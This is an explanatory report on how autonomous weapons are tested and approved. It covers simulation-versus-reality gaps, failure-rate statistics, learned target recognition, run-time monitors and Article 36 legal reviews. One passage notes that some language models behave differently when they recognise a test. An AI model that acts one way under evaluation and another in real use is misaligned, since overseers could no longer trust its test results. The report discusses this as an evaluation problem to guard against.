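One experiment produced both errors on the same course. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the drives in a simulated copy. They tested two kinds of driving software. The modular system detected obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. The end-to-end system used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed.

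They also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the real car moved but received simulated images. In mixed-reality runs, the car used its real sensors, and a computer added virtual objects to what they recorded. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

| System and setting | Real | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
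|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the harder course, the pure simulation made the modular system look safer than it was and the end-to-end system look much worse than it was. A buyer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the wrong system. A general safety margin could not correct for this, because the errors for the two systems were in opposite directions.

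To find the cause, the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles so it did not have to detect them. It then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so sensing had caused the failures. The simulated car also travelled 30 per cent too far at a given throttle and turned left in a circle 45 per cent too tight, but these errors mattered less.

The samples are small. By the trial-count formula, even eight simulated runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. A slow car in a laboratory also differs greatly from an aircraft over farmland. Still, the test with exact obstacle positions supports the explanation, and sensing could plausibly cause similar trouble for a weapon that has to recognise radars.

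Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests in every row. Weapons testers could do the same by flying an unarmed aircraft over real fields while a computer adds radars and pedestrians to its camera images. The aircraft would fly in real wind and light without endangering anyone. But each run would need a real flight, so testers could not do 30,000 runs this way.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used automated search to find faults in small drones. Field tests reproduced four of six simulated faults. The other two revealed differences between simulation and reality in how the drones handled geofences and failsafes, which the radar-search aircraft would depend on when it lost its position in fog.

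*FlightDiffusion* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports statistically equivalent overall performance in simulation and reality across nine manoeuvres, including landing and avoiding collisions, each flown 20 times in each setting. However, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small. With 20 flights per setting, a test could easily miss a drop in a manoeuvre's success rate from 95 per cent in simulation to 80 per cent in reality.

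### Checking a simulator against live tests

Testers need to validate the simulator as well as the weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets rules for programmes that use simulated results in place of required live data. The organisation responsible for the tests must first accredit the simulation, which means approving it for a specific use. Approval for testing whether a weapon recognises radars over open farmland by day would not cover testing whether it recognises them in a town at night.

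The manual calls for a repeated cycle of "predict, live test, refine". The prediction should come before the live test because engineers who have already seen the live result can adjust almost any simulator to match it. The accreditation plan must also state at the start how much uncertainty is acceptable.

For the radar-search aircraft, the simulator might predict that the software will recognise 90 per cent of radars from 600 metres in light haze. Testers then fly 40 live passes, and the software recognises 31 radars instead of the expected 36. If the prediction were right, a result this low would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the simulator probably overestimates how well the software performs. Engineers might find that the simulated haze is too thin and thicken it. They then need to predict the results of new flights, since matching the 40 flights that prompted the correction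 would prove little.

A single live run is a poor check on a simulation because real runs of the same case can give different results. In one track test from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 metres across repeated runs. In another, the simulator predicted a closest distance of 5.85 metres, but the car came within 1.94 metres on the first real run.

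The simulation also has to be checked as a whole. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, advises testers to focus on whether the components and the environment together represent the real system well enough for the intended use. In the simulated radar search, for example, each part could be accurate but the camera images could still reach the software a tenth of a second too early, which would make the aircraft seem quicker to break off an attack than it really is.

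Research often measures the gap between simulation and reality in only one way. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of this gap for self-driving cars and found only 61 that reported more than one family of measures, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety. More realistic images help, but an evaluator needs to know whether a system would get the same result in simulated and real tests.

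Testers should also keep simulated and live results separate. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) takes its statistics from simulated flights and treats real ones, in a netted cage with a safety pilot, only as demonstrations that the system can fly. Combining the two in one rate can hide a serious problem. If a weapon had no failures in 30,000 simulated missions and one in 50 live flights, the combined rate would be about 1 in 30,000. The live flights alone suggest a rate of about 1 in 50, and are compatible with one as high as 9 per cent. An evaluator who saw those figures should doubt the simulator's accuracy.

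### What stays outside the simulator

Every simulator leaves things out, and careful developers list them. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes a simulated drone that flies without satellite navigation, and includes a long list of the simulator's limitations. The virtual sensors do not fully reproduce the effects of temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference. The simulator has no complete model of gusts and turbulence, and the tests did not cover stalls or delays in the motors. A buyer should ask for such a list and be wary of a manufacturer that doesn't have one.

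*Computing on the Fly* (2026) argues that researchers need to understand which differences between simulation and reality affect safety and which affect only performance. Testers can investigate this by changing an uncertain setting and running the tests again. For example, if doubling the strength of the simulated gusts only makes the aircraft slower to find radars, a rough model of the gusts may be good enough, but if the stronger gusts carry the aircraft over its boundary, the model needs better data.

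*REBAR* says that its simulation cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware withstands deliberate tampering. Both tests need real equipment. *REBAR* also says that breaking principles down into observables takes a lot of work from people who understand both robots and the military task. The list of observables, like a hazard analysis, leaves out anything that nobody thought of.

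Human behaviour is probably the hardest thing to simulate. Kott and colleagues warn that the interaction between autonomous agents and their operators is harder to model reliably than the agents alone, because people adapt. Bystanders also adapt, and nobody can ethically put civilians in danger to see how they behave. The US manual accepts simulation where live tests would be unsafe, but those cases have the least live data for checking the simulation.

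Testers can still find out how much their guesses matter by simulating the attack on the radar with a man who freezes, one who runs away, and one who runs toward the radar to warn the crew. If the aircraft breaks off in time in all three cases, the guess makes little difference. If it breaks off only for the man who freezes, the failure rate depends on how frightened people behave, which testers cannot learn from more simulations.

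## Why learned components make the criteria hard to determine

Checking the code reveals little about target recognition learned from data, and this problem remains unsolved. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes learned components as resistant to traditional verification because engineers cannot readily interpret their contents, and because their behaviour depends heavily on the data.

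### How a learned component is made

Suppose engineers have 20,000 heat-camera pictures of vehicles, and people have labelled each one "radar" or "not radar". The recognition software is a neural network, a long calculation that turns the brightness of all the pixels in a picture into a single score between 0 and 1. The calculation contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. These start at random values, so the first scores are useless.

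Training repeats three steps:

1. The network scores a small batch of pictures.
2. A formula measures the error, which is how far the scores are from the labels.
3. The training program works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

For each weight, the rule is:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

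If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.0002, the slope is 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.002.

After many thousands of batches, the engineers stop training the network and test it on pictures they kept back. Colijn and Podar note that data scientists commonly choose these pictures by splitting the original collection at random. The test pictures therefore come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training pictures. A high score shows the network can handle more pictures of the same kind.

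Training will use any pattern that reduces the error. If most of the radars in the training data stand on bare earth and most of the vans are on roads, the weights may give bare earth a high score, even though nobody specified this and no line of code records it.

### No specification to test against

A written requirement for the recognition network would have to define what a radar looks like from every angle and in every kind of weather. Engineers cannot write that definition, so they train the network on labelled pictures instead. Those pictures serve as the definition, including any that someone labelled wrongly.

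*SoK* (2026) finds the same difficulty in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Evaluators check a list of claims, such as supported versions and key sizes, one at a time. The behaviour of a learned component is "a learned function, not a list", and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. It is still an open question what evaluators should require of such a component and how they should check it.

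Evaluators of the radar-search aircraft can set a requirement for results, such as no more than one false alarm per thousand civilian vehicles. This lets them test the targeting criterion, but only for the mix of vehicles the testers chose. Coverage measures designed for hand-written code add almost nothing, because processing a single image can run nearly every line of the network's program.

### When the field differs from the training data

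A network can pass its test and then do badly in the field because conditions occur there in different proportions. Suppose snow appears in 2 per cent of the test pictures, and the network wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of civilian vehicles without snow and 2.5 per cent of those with snow. Its overall false-alarm rate is just under 0.1 per cent, so it meets the 0.1 per cent threshold. If the army uses the same network in a winter campaign in which 60 per cent of vehicles have snow on them, the rate rises to about 1.5 per cent.

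In this example, testers could have foreseen the problem by reporting the results for snow separately, but they can't do this for a condition that appears in none of their pictures. Armed forces may have few pictures of an enemy's newest equipment. UNIDIR warns that problems with the quality, availability and bias of data may lead to unpredictable and harmful results.

Conditions also change during a war, so the situations in which a network is used can differ more and more from its training data. Colijn and Podar call this "data drift". They also describe a broader "model drift", in which the correct answer changes, for instance when a legal definition is revised. They argue from general principles and do not measure how quickly a weapon's accuracy falls, but the mechanism is well understood.

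Drift can make a targeting rating out of date even while the aircraft is in a hangar. Testers could check the rating each month against new pictures, but small samples reveal some changes much better than others. Testers would notice if the detection rate fell from 95 to 80 per cent, because the network would recognise about 160 of 200 new radar pictures of targets instead of 190. A tripling of false alarms from one to three per thousand would be harder to notice, because testers would expect fewer than one in 200 civilian pictures at either rate.

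### Small changes to the input

A network can give very different scores to two pictures that look the same to a person, partly because it combines small contributions from many pixels. In a simplified example, a picture has 100,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to any one of them moves the score by 0.000005. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by 0.5, which could make the network classify a van as a radar. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.002.

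So an aircraft can cope well with ordinary camera noise and still be vulnerable to changes an opponent chooses deliberately. The trial-count formula does not cover deliberate changes because it assumes that cases arise at random. A false-alarm rate measured on 3,000 ordinary vehicles is little help in predicting the rate for vehicles altered to fool the software. Evaluators need a separate test in which specialists try to cause errors. Even if the specialists fail, an enemy may find a method they did not think of.

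### Retraining

Suppose the network misses radars under camouflage nets, and the engineers retrain it with 500 new pictures of nets. They test the old and new versions on the same 10,000 pictures. The old version gets 300 wrong and the new one 200. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but it may have corrected 250 of the old errors and made 150 errors on pictures that the old version got right.

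This can happen because the network uses the same weights for many kinds of vehicle. Adjusting these weights to raise the score of a radar under a net can also raise the score of a lorry under a tarpaulin. The network has no separate rule for lorries, whereas in written code a programmer can often change the rule for nets without changing the rule for lorries.

*SoK* points out that a learned component's version changes when its weights do. Strictly, each retraining therefore produces a new component, and earlier trials tested a different one. If a force retrains every month, and showing a low false-alarm rate takes about 3,000 vehicles, the testers would need about 3,000 vehicle passes a month.

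Testers could reduce the work by replaying recordings from earlier flights through the new network and checking every case where its answer changed. This would reveal a changed answer about a lorry under a tarpaulin if someone had recorded one. A recording cannot show what a second look from a new angle would have revealed, so testers would still have to repeat some of the flights.

### Learning after deployment

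The difficulties are worse if the weights can change during a mission. Suppose the aircraft treats a large fire after an attack as confirmation that it hit a radar, and adjusts its weights to match. A delivery van also burns, so after wrongly attacking one, the aircraft would give similar vans higher scores and be more likely to attack another.

Aircraft that started with identical software would also come to differ. After a week, a force of 50 would have 50 different networks, none of which evaluators had tested. A predictability rating for that type of aircraft would then describe only the aircraft as delivered.

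Bruun and colleagues report that several participants in their 2022 workshop considered weapons that keep learning in use inherently indiscriminate, however a commander uses them. A few others replied that such learning could make a weapon more reliable if the capability had been tested and reviewed beforehand. That reply is stronger for narrow adjustments, such as learning how a worn motor responds, because engineers can limit the adjustment and test both extremes. It is much weaker for target recognition, because nobody can list in advance what the weapon might come to treat as a target.

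A force can get much of the benefit of a system that learns during use by recording data in the field, retraining the system at a base, and testing the new version before deploying it. Christen and colleagues give a system a medium rather than a high score for learning if people suspend its training and test it before fielding.

### Right answers for unknown reasons

An engineer can print every weight in a network and still not know why it flagged a vehicle, because a weight has no meaning by itself and a score depends on millions of them. So even if the behaviour recorder stores the picture and the score, and investigators can reproduce a wrongful attack exactly, they may not find a reason that would help them prevent the next one.

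A network that associates radars with bare earth might recognise every radar on a test range where they all stand on bare earth, so correct answers don't show that it has learned what a radar looks like. Engineers can investigate by covering parts of a picture and measuring how the network's score changes. If the score drops sharply when they cover the ground but barely changes when they cover the antenna, the network is relying on the ground rather than the radar. But this test only shows which parts of that picture matter, and the network may rely on something else in the next one.

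The targeting criterion requires transparency as well as reliability, so opacity directly affects the rating. It may also affect the legal assessment. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets if nobody can explain its outcome.

Colijn and Podar go further and write that "it is impossible to control or measure what we do not understand". This is too strong as a claim about measurement. Doctors measured the effects of many drugs before anyone knew how they worked, and testers can count false alarms without knowing what causes them. Understanding matters when testers want to apply those counts to untested conditions. An engineer who knows that the network relies on the shape of the antenna can foresee trouble with folded antennas, but couldn't predict it from the false-alarm rate alone.

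### Predictability and understandability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities, so a weapon can have either one without the other. A predictable system does what people expect, and an understandable one acts for reasons people can follow.

| | Understandable | Not understandable |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A timer that ends permission to attack after 30 minutes | A network that recognises radars consistently in its approved conditions, though nobody knows how |
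| **Unpredictable** | A rule to attack the nearest radar, when the radars keep moving | A network that sometimes flags vans, with no pattern that anyone can find |

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Bruun and colleagues distinguish technical predictability, which is whether a system performs as it did in tests, from the user's ability to foresee its effects. The engineers may know that the aircraft confuses radars with one model of fire engine. If nobody tells the officer, the error will surprise her, even though the aircraft performs as it did in its tests.

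The workshop participants thought that a user should know several things about the weapon, including which people or objects it could attack, what might trigger an attack, how the surroundings could affect it, and how likely it is to misidentify a target. Several thought it unreasonable to require users to understand the programming in depth. That seems right for the officer using the weapon, who needs a reliable forecast of its behavior. The people who approve the weapon need to know more, because they must decide how far the test results apply to places where nobody has flown it.

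### The two Zurich criteria

Christen and colleagues address these matters mainly through two criteria, one from the behavioural group and one from the operator group.

| Criterion and core question | Green | Amber | Red | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability:** Can people predict what the system does within its intended use? | Machine learning is in use, but "no unpredicted behavior has ever emerged" | Rare emergent behaviour, which people could explain afterwards and which had no serious consequences | Behaviour is hard to predict, and emergent behaviour is likely and hard to explain | The system is fully programmed, with no machine learning |
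| **Training data:** Do operators have access to the initial training data, to help them understand the system? | The data is available and can explain the learning behaviour | There are open questions about the data or the learning | Nobody can reproduce the learning behaviour | The system has no learning capacities |

The less a system is tested, the more likely it is to be rated green for predictability. If an aircraft does something unpredicted on 2 per cent of its flights, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing unpredicted will happen in its first five flights, so it would probably be rated green. The chance that nothing unpredicted happens in 200 flights is less than 2 per cent, so the manufacturer could protect the rating by ending the tests early.

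A better-tested aircraft can also get a worse colour. An aircraft that has flown five times without a surprise fits green, although its true rate of surprises could be as high as 45 per cent. Another that has had one harmless surprise in 3,000 flights fits amber, even though its rate is very probably below 0.2 per cent.

Christen and colleagues call for "extensive testing" under this criterion, so a careful evaluator would not give a green rating after five flights. But they do not define "extensive". The rating also requires predictions to compare with the results. If nobody wrote down what the aircraft was expected to do, almost any behaviour can seem normal afterwards.

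Evaluators could fix both problems by asking officers to forecast each trial in writing, for example "It will attack between 8 and 10 radars and no other vehicle." The evaluators would then report the share of trials that fell outside the forecast, along with an upper bound on the true rate, given the number of trials. The forecasts have to be narrow enough to be useful, since a forecast of between 0 and 1,000 attacks would always be right.

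The grey rating would exempt any fully programmed weapon from the predictability criterion. Christen and colleagues advise using this rating cautiously because the systems are autonomous. That caution is sensible, since programmed machines can also surprise people, as the drone boat under tow did.

The training-data criterion has a similar loophole. The radar-search aircraft cannot learn in flight, so a lenient evaluator might decide it has no learning capacities and rate it grey, even though its recognition comes entirely from training data. The officer is also unlikely to learn anything from access to 20,000 training pictures, but a one-page count of how many show snow, nets or folded antennas would be very useful. Christen and colleagues acknowledge that national security may also prevent a manufacturer from releasing the data. In that case, an evaluator with the right clearance could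 inspect it for her.

### What engineers can do

**Freezing the network** means fixing its weights before the final trials. A checksum can then confirm that the deployed version is the one the testers examined. Freezing prevents the network from learning after deployment, but it doesn't address errors caused by snow, new camouflage or hostile changes to the input. If the network becomes outdated, its operators must either keep using it or retrain it and test it again.

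Formal verification might prove, for example, that no small change in brightness will make an image classifier label a particular picture of a van as a radar. The proof would cover only pictures close to that one.

Larger networks are also harder to verify. In many networks, each unit of the calculation is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work can still grow extremely fast as networks get larger. Proof is therefore practical for some small networks that control movement, but much harder for large ones that recognise objects.

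**Confidence estimates** are supposed to show how likely an answer is to be right. If a network gives each of 1,000 vehicles a 90 per cent chance of being a radar, about 900 should be radars. Engineers can check the estimates against labelled pictures and adjust them, but the adjusted estimates depend on the mix of pictures used.

Suppose half the pictures in that check showed radars. A confidence of 90 per cent then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a radar. In the search area, only 1 vehicle in 100 is a radar, so the odds before looking are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8 per cent chance that the vehicle is a radar. An officer who told the aircraft to attack at "90 per cent confidence" would be approving attacks on vehicles that were probably civilian.

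**Run-time monitors**, the simple separate programs that enforce limits, don't depend on anyone understanding the network. A monitor can block an attack outside the boundary or after the time limit, whatever score the network gives. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a growing need for such monitoring, because models differ from reality, which limits how much people can trust checks made at the design stage.

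A monitor works best for limits that someone can write as a rule and an instrument can measure, such as whether the aircraft is inside the square. It is less suited to checking whether a vehicle is really a radar, because it would need its own recognition software to do so.

Designers could add a second network and allow an attack only if both agree. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000. But the errors may not be independent, because engineers may have trained both networks on the same pictures. If the second network repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both will wrongly flag 1 in 200. A monitor also needs reliable information. If it takes the aircraft's position from the same jammed receiver as the main software, it will not stop the aircraft from crossing the boundary.

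### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. In December 2022, learned software controlled it in flight for the first time, as part of a DARPA programme on air combat. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights over several days with software from four developers, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from simulation, which he considered normal.

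An earlier agent in the programme had beaten a human pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agent's developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its wins were therefore not evidence that it could fly safely.

The 21 test flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against an F-16 with a human pilot (DefenseScoop, 2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

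This is good evidence that learned software can fly a fighter through difficult manoeuvres under supervision, but weak evidence that it rarely fails. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, a record of no interventions would be compatible with pilots having to intervene on up to 13 per cent of flights in the long run. The team also changed the software between flights, by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

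The safety pilots acted as run-time monitors. Kohler explains that the high risk and the lack of independent control had previously kept machine learning out of such systems. In the nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) while closing at 1,200 miles per hour. They would have covered that distance in just over a second, so a pilot had to recognise trouble well before then, and an uncrewed weapon has nobody on board to do this.

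Testing has since moved to aircraft closer to those in regular use. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a control kit, with a pilot on board who could take over with a switch. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in real warfare. Flying an aircraft is a different task from choosing what to attack, so the flights do not show whether an agent could tell a radar from a van.

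### Controllers built on language models

Some experimental drones take their instructions from large language models. These models can respond to almost any written instruction, so their range of possible inputs is far wider than that of a network that only scores pictures of vehicles. They may also give different answers to the same question, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Engineers can turn off this randomness, but a slight change in wording may still change the answer.

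Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

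Amodei made the statement during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military. That accusation concerns who should decide, and does not address Amodei's claim about reliability. Amodei gave no error rates, so an evaluator should treat his claim as an informed judgement. It carries some weight because he was arguing against a use of his own product.

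OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, reached an agreement with the Pentagon that same week. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but it relies on the contract and the method of deployment, not on a finding about reliability. The contract prohibits the models from independently directing such weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Read alone, that wording would allow the models to direct the weapons independently where no law, regulation or policy requires human control.

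OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only on remote servers, and such weapons would need them on board. Relying on a remote server is a practical obstacle for a drone under jamming. The argument is less convincing for a weapon with a working link, which could receive its targets from a server. OpenAI says it also has safety software and its own staff to prevent its models from being used in such weapons.

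Some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an obvious trial may not carry over to a real mission. Testers can make trials look as much like ordinary use as possible and compare the results with field records.

### Is unpredictability a reason to prohibit a weapon?

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that "unpredictable autonomous weapon systems should be expressly ruled out", mainly because of their indiscriminate effects. Its proposed ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Depending on how states interpreted "sufficiently", it might include a weapon that performs consistently for reasons nobody knows.

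The participants in Bruun and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that the law already forbids a "predictably unpredictable" weapon if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. Several experts gave the example of a weapon that attacks everything that moves. This is an odd example because such a weapon is easy to predict, and it is unlawful because users cannot direct it at a specific military objective.

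Beyond such extreme cases, participants agreed on little. Humanitarian law sets no standard of predictability, and some participants thought the acceptable level would often depend on where and how a commander uses the weapon. The United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where a weapon will attack, provided that it attacks only targets that fit its target profile, inside a set area. On that view, the officer need not know which of the 10 radars her aircraft will attack first, but uncertainty about whether it will attack a van is not acceptable. A ban that treated these two kinds of uncertainty alike would be hard to defend.

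Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that predictability is a matter of degree, so no obvious line separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. They would assess it alongside other risk factors, including the warhead, the people nearby and the safeguards. A very unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable under some conditions if it could do almost no harm. Hardware also limits what a weapon can do. An aircraft with one small warhead can make only one wrongful attack per flight, no matter how erratic its software is.

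The lack of an obvious line does not rule out a ban, since governments set speed limits even though speed is also a matter of degree. The argument about other risk factors is stronger, because an unpredictable choice of route over an empty sea does not deserve the same treatment as an unpredictable choice of target in a town.

But a risk assessment needs an estimate of how likely harm is, and nobody knows that for an unpredictable weapon. Blanchard and colleagues adjust the estimate for the quality of the evidence. In their example, a wrongful attack that seems unlikely on weak evidence could count as equal in risk to an event one likelihood band higher that is backed by strong evidence. In their illustrative risk matrix, that would raise a hazard of major severity from "low" to "high". This is a better way to treat the aircraft with five uneventful flights than giving it a green rating.

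The bands are too wide for weapons. The lowest runs from 0 to 20 per cent, so if evaluators applied the matrix to each flight, they would still rate an aircraft as low risk when good evidence showed that it made a major error on one flight in six. Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point, and a version for real weapons would need much narrower bands at the bottom of the scale.

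## Who sets the pass mark and who decides

After the trials, someone has to decide whether the weapon may enter service. Suppose the radar-search aircraft wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 3,000 independent encounters, and the threshold is one per thousand. The measured rate is a third of the threshold, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1.6 per thousand, so the testers have not shown that the aircraft meets the threshold.

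The aircraft fails if the manufacturer has to prove that it meets the threshold, but passes if the ministry has to prove that it doesn't. Officials therefore need to set both the threshold and the burden of proof before the trials, because afterwards they could pick the rule that gives the result they want.

They could also restrict the aircraft to places with fewer civilian vehicles, or order more trials, rather than simply approve or reject it. About 1,700 further encounters without a failure would bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one per thousand. But testers who keep adding trials until a weapon passes will eventually pass some bad ones.

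### Kinds of threshold

An absolute failure rate is the simplest kind of threshold, but its unit matters a great deal. Even a strict-sounding limit of one false alarm per thousand civilian vehicles could mean about one wrongful attack per mission in the search area, which has 990 of them.

A ministry could instead start from the harm it is willing to tolerate. If it expects 2,000 missions a year and would accept at most one wrongful attack a year, the threshold is one per 2,000 missions, or about one per 2 million civilian vehicles. Testers would need about 6,000 missions without a wrongful attack, according to the trial-count formula. If the force later flies ten times as many missions, the same threshold allows ten wrongful attacks a year, so the approval should state the expected number of missions a year.

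Another approach is to require that the new weapon be no worse than the one it replaces. This avoids choosing a number for tolerable harm, but it is hard to test. Suppose an older missile hit the wrong object in 4 of 200 strikes, and the new aircraft does so in 3 of 200 trials. The aircraft looks slightly better, but its true error rate could plausibly be from 3 percentage points lower to 2 points higher than the missile's.

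No trial can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal, so officials have to decide how much worse a new weapon may be than the one it replaces. If both weapons really fail 2 per cent of the time and the margin is 1 percentage point, testers need about 2,400 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the new one is within the margin. If the ministry allows the same margin at every replacement, the fifth new weapon could be 5 percentage points worse than the original.

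The older weapon's record may also be misleading. Its crews may have used it in easier places, or some of its wrongful strikes may have gone uninvestigated. Comparisons with human soldiers have similar problems.

The third kind is a limit that no advantage can offset. Suppose one aircraft finds 9 of 10 radars but attacks outside its boundary once in 300 flights, while another finds 7 of 10 and never attacks outside its boundary. A weighted total might favour the first, but a hard limit on attacks outside the boundary would rule it out until engineers had fixed the fault.

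A hard limit also needs a minimum number of trials and evidence about the design, such as evidence that the weapon has a run-time monitor with its own source of position data. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass by testing very little.

It makes sense to apply hard limits first and then an absolute rate. Comparing the weapons that remain with the older weapon can help officials choose among them, but officials should not accept a bad weapon just because the one it replaces was also bad.

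### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". It leaves each state to organise the work. Military lawyers usually advise on the law, while engineers, doctors and weapons specialists supply the evidence. For the radar-search aircraft, a thorough review would go through these steps:

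1. The reviewers define what they are reviewing. This includes the aircraft, its recognition network, the target profile, any software on the ground, and the stated conditions of use.
2. They check whether a treaty already bans or restricts this type of weapon. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, for example, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, but none on autonomous weapons.
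3. They apply the general prohibitions. The warhead must not cause unnecessary suffering, and users must be able to direct the weapon at a military objective and limit its effects.
4. They ask whether an officer could obey the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions when using the aircraft as intended. This step relies most on the behavioural evidence, including false alarms, aborted attacks, boundary breaches and the officer's ability to forecast what the aircraft will do.
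5. They advise the ministry to approve the aircraft, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

The reviewers need the manufacturer's summary and also the raw results, including the mix of vehicles in each test and the list of what the simulator leaves out.

The protocol does not require a state to publish its reviews, and much of the evidence is secret, so few outsiders see either. A neighbouring state or a civilian living in the search area usually cannot find out what error rate the reviewers accepted. It is reasonable to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, since an enemy could exploit them, but secrecy also means that two states could review the same aircraft, reach opposite conclusions and never find out why.

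### Where learned software strains the review

Timing is the first difficulty. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper from a British non-profit named after the treaty provision, says that reviews should run from study and development to adoption. An early review gives engineers time to change the design, but the recognition network may not exist yet. By the time the network is final, the ministry may have spent so much that rejecting the aircraft is very difficult.

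Updates make this worse. If a review takes three months and engineers retrain the network every month, a version is already three updates old when reviewers approve it. The force must then fly either that old network or a newer one that nobody has reviewed.

Reviewers could approve a range of updates in advance. They might let engineers add pictures of new camouflage if each new version passes a fixed set of tests, but require another review before engineers add a new type of target. This would work only if the engineers did not train the network on the test pictures and someone outside the project replaced those pictures regularly.

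States have disagreed over which changes should require a new review. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the UN's expert group to remove the word "significant" from a draft provision on repeating reviews, saying it invited "unnecessarily permissive interpretations". The concern is fair because a change as small as a lower score for attacks can matter greatly. But a full legal review after every corrected typing error would waste lawyers' time. A rule based on which functions a change could affect would be clearer than one based on the size of the change.

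The hardest problem for reviewers is accounting for where a weapon will be used. They can judge a rifle without knowing which field a soldier will stand in, but the share of the aircraft's attacks that hit radars depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Mexico told the expert group that reviews are needed to identify a weapon's uses and the necessary conditions in advance, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Those conditions then have to reach the officer who launches the aircraft. If a review limits clutter to 300 vehicles per square kilometre, she must know the limit and have a way to count the vehicles for it to protect anyone.

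### Proposals for better reviews

Article 36 proposed questions for reviewers in four areas. The table applies them to the radar search.

| Area | What reviewers would ask | Example from the radar search |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Are the parts that identify, select and attack targets predictable, reliable and transparent enough? | Can the engineers explain how the network sorts vehicles into categories? |
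| Information for the user | What else fits the target profile, and can the commander know enough about where and when force will be used? | Do fire engines with folded ladders fit the profile? |
| Judgement and intervention | How long will the weapon run, how many attacks can it make, and can someone stop it or change its limits? | Does a recall order work under jamming? |
| Accountability | Who answers for command decisions, and who for technical performance? | Who approved a lower score for attacks? |

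According to the paper, the answers affect each other. A weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter mission than one with a narrow profile. The paper also covers weapons whose parts are in different places. If an armed drone that a person used to control starts taking its targets from a separate computer, reviewers would have to examine the whole arrangement again, even though the drone itself has not changed.

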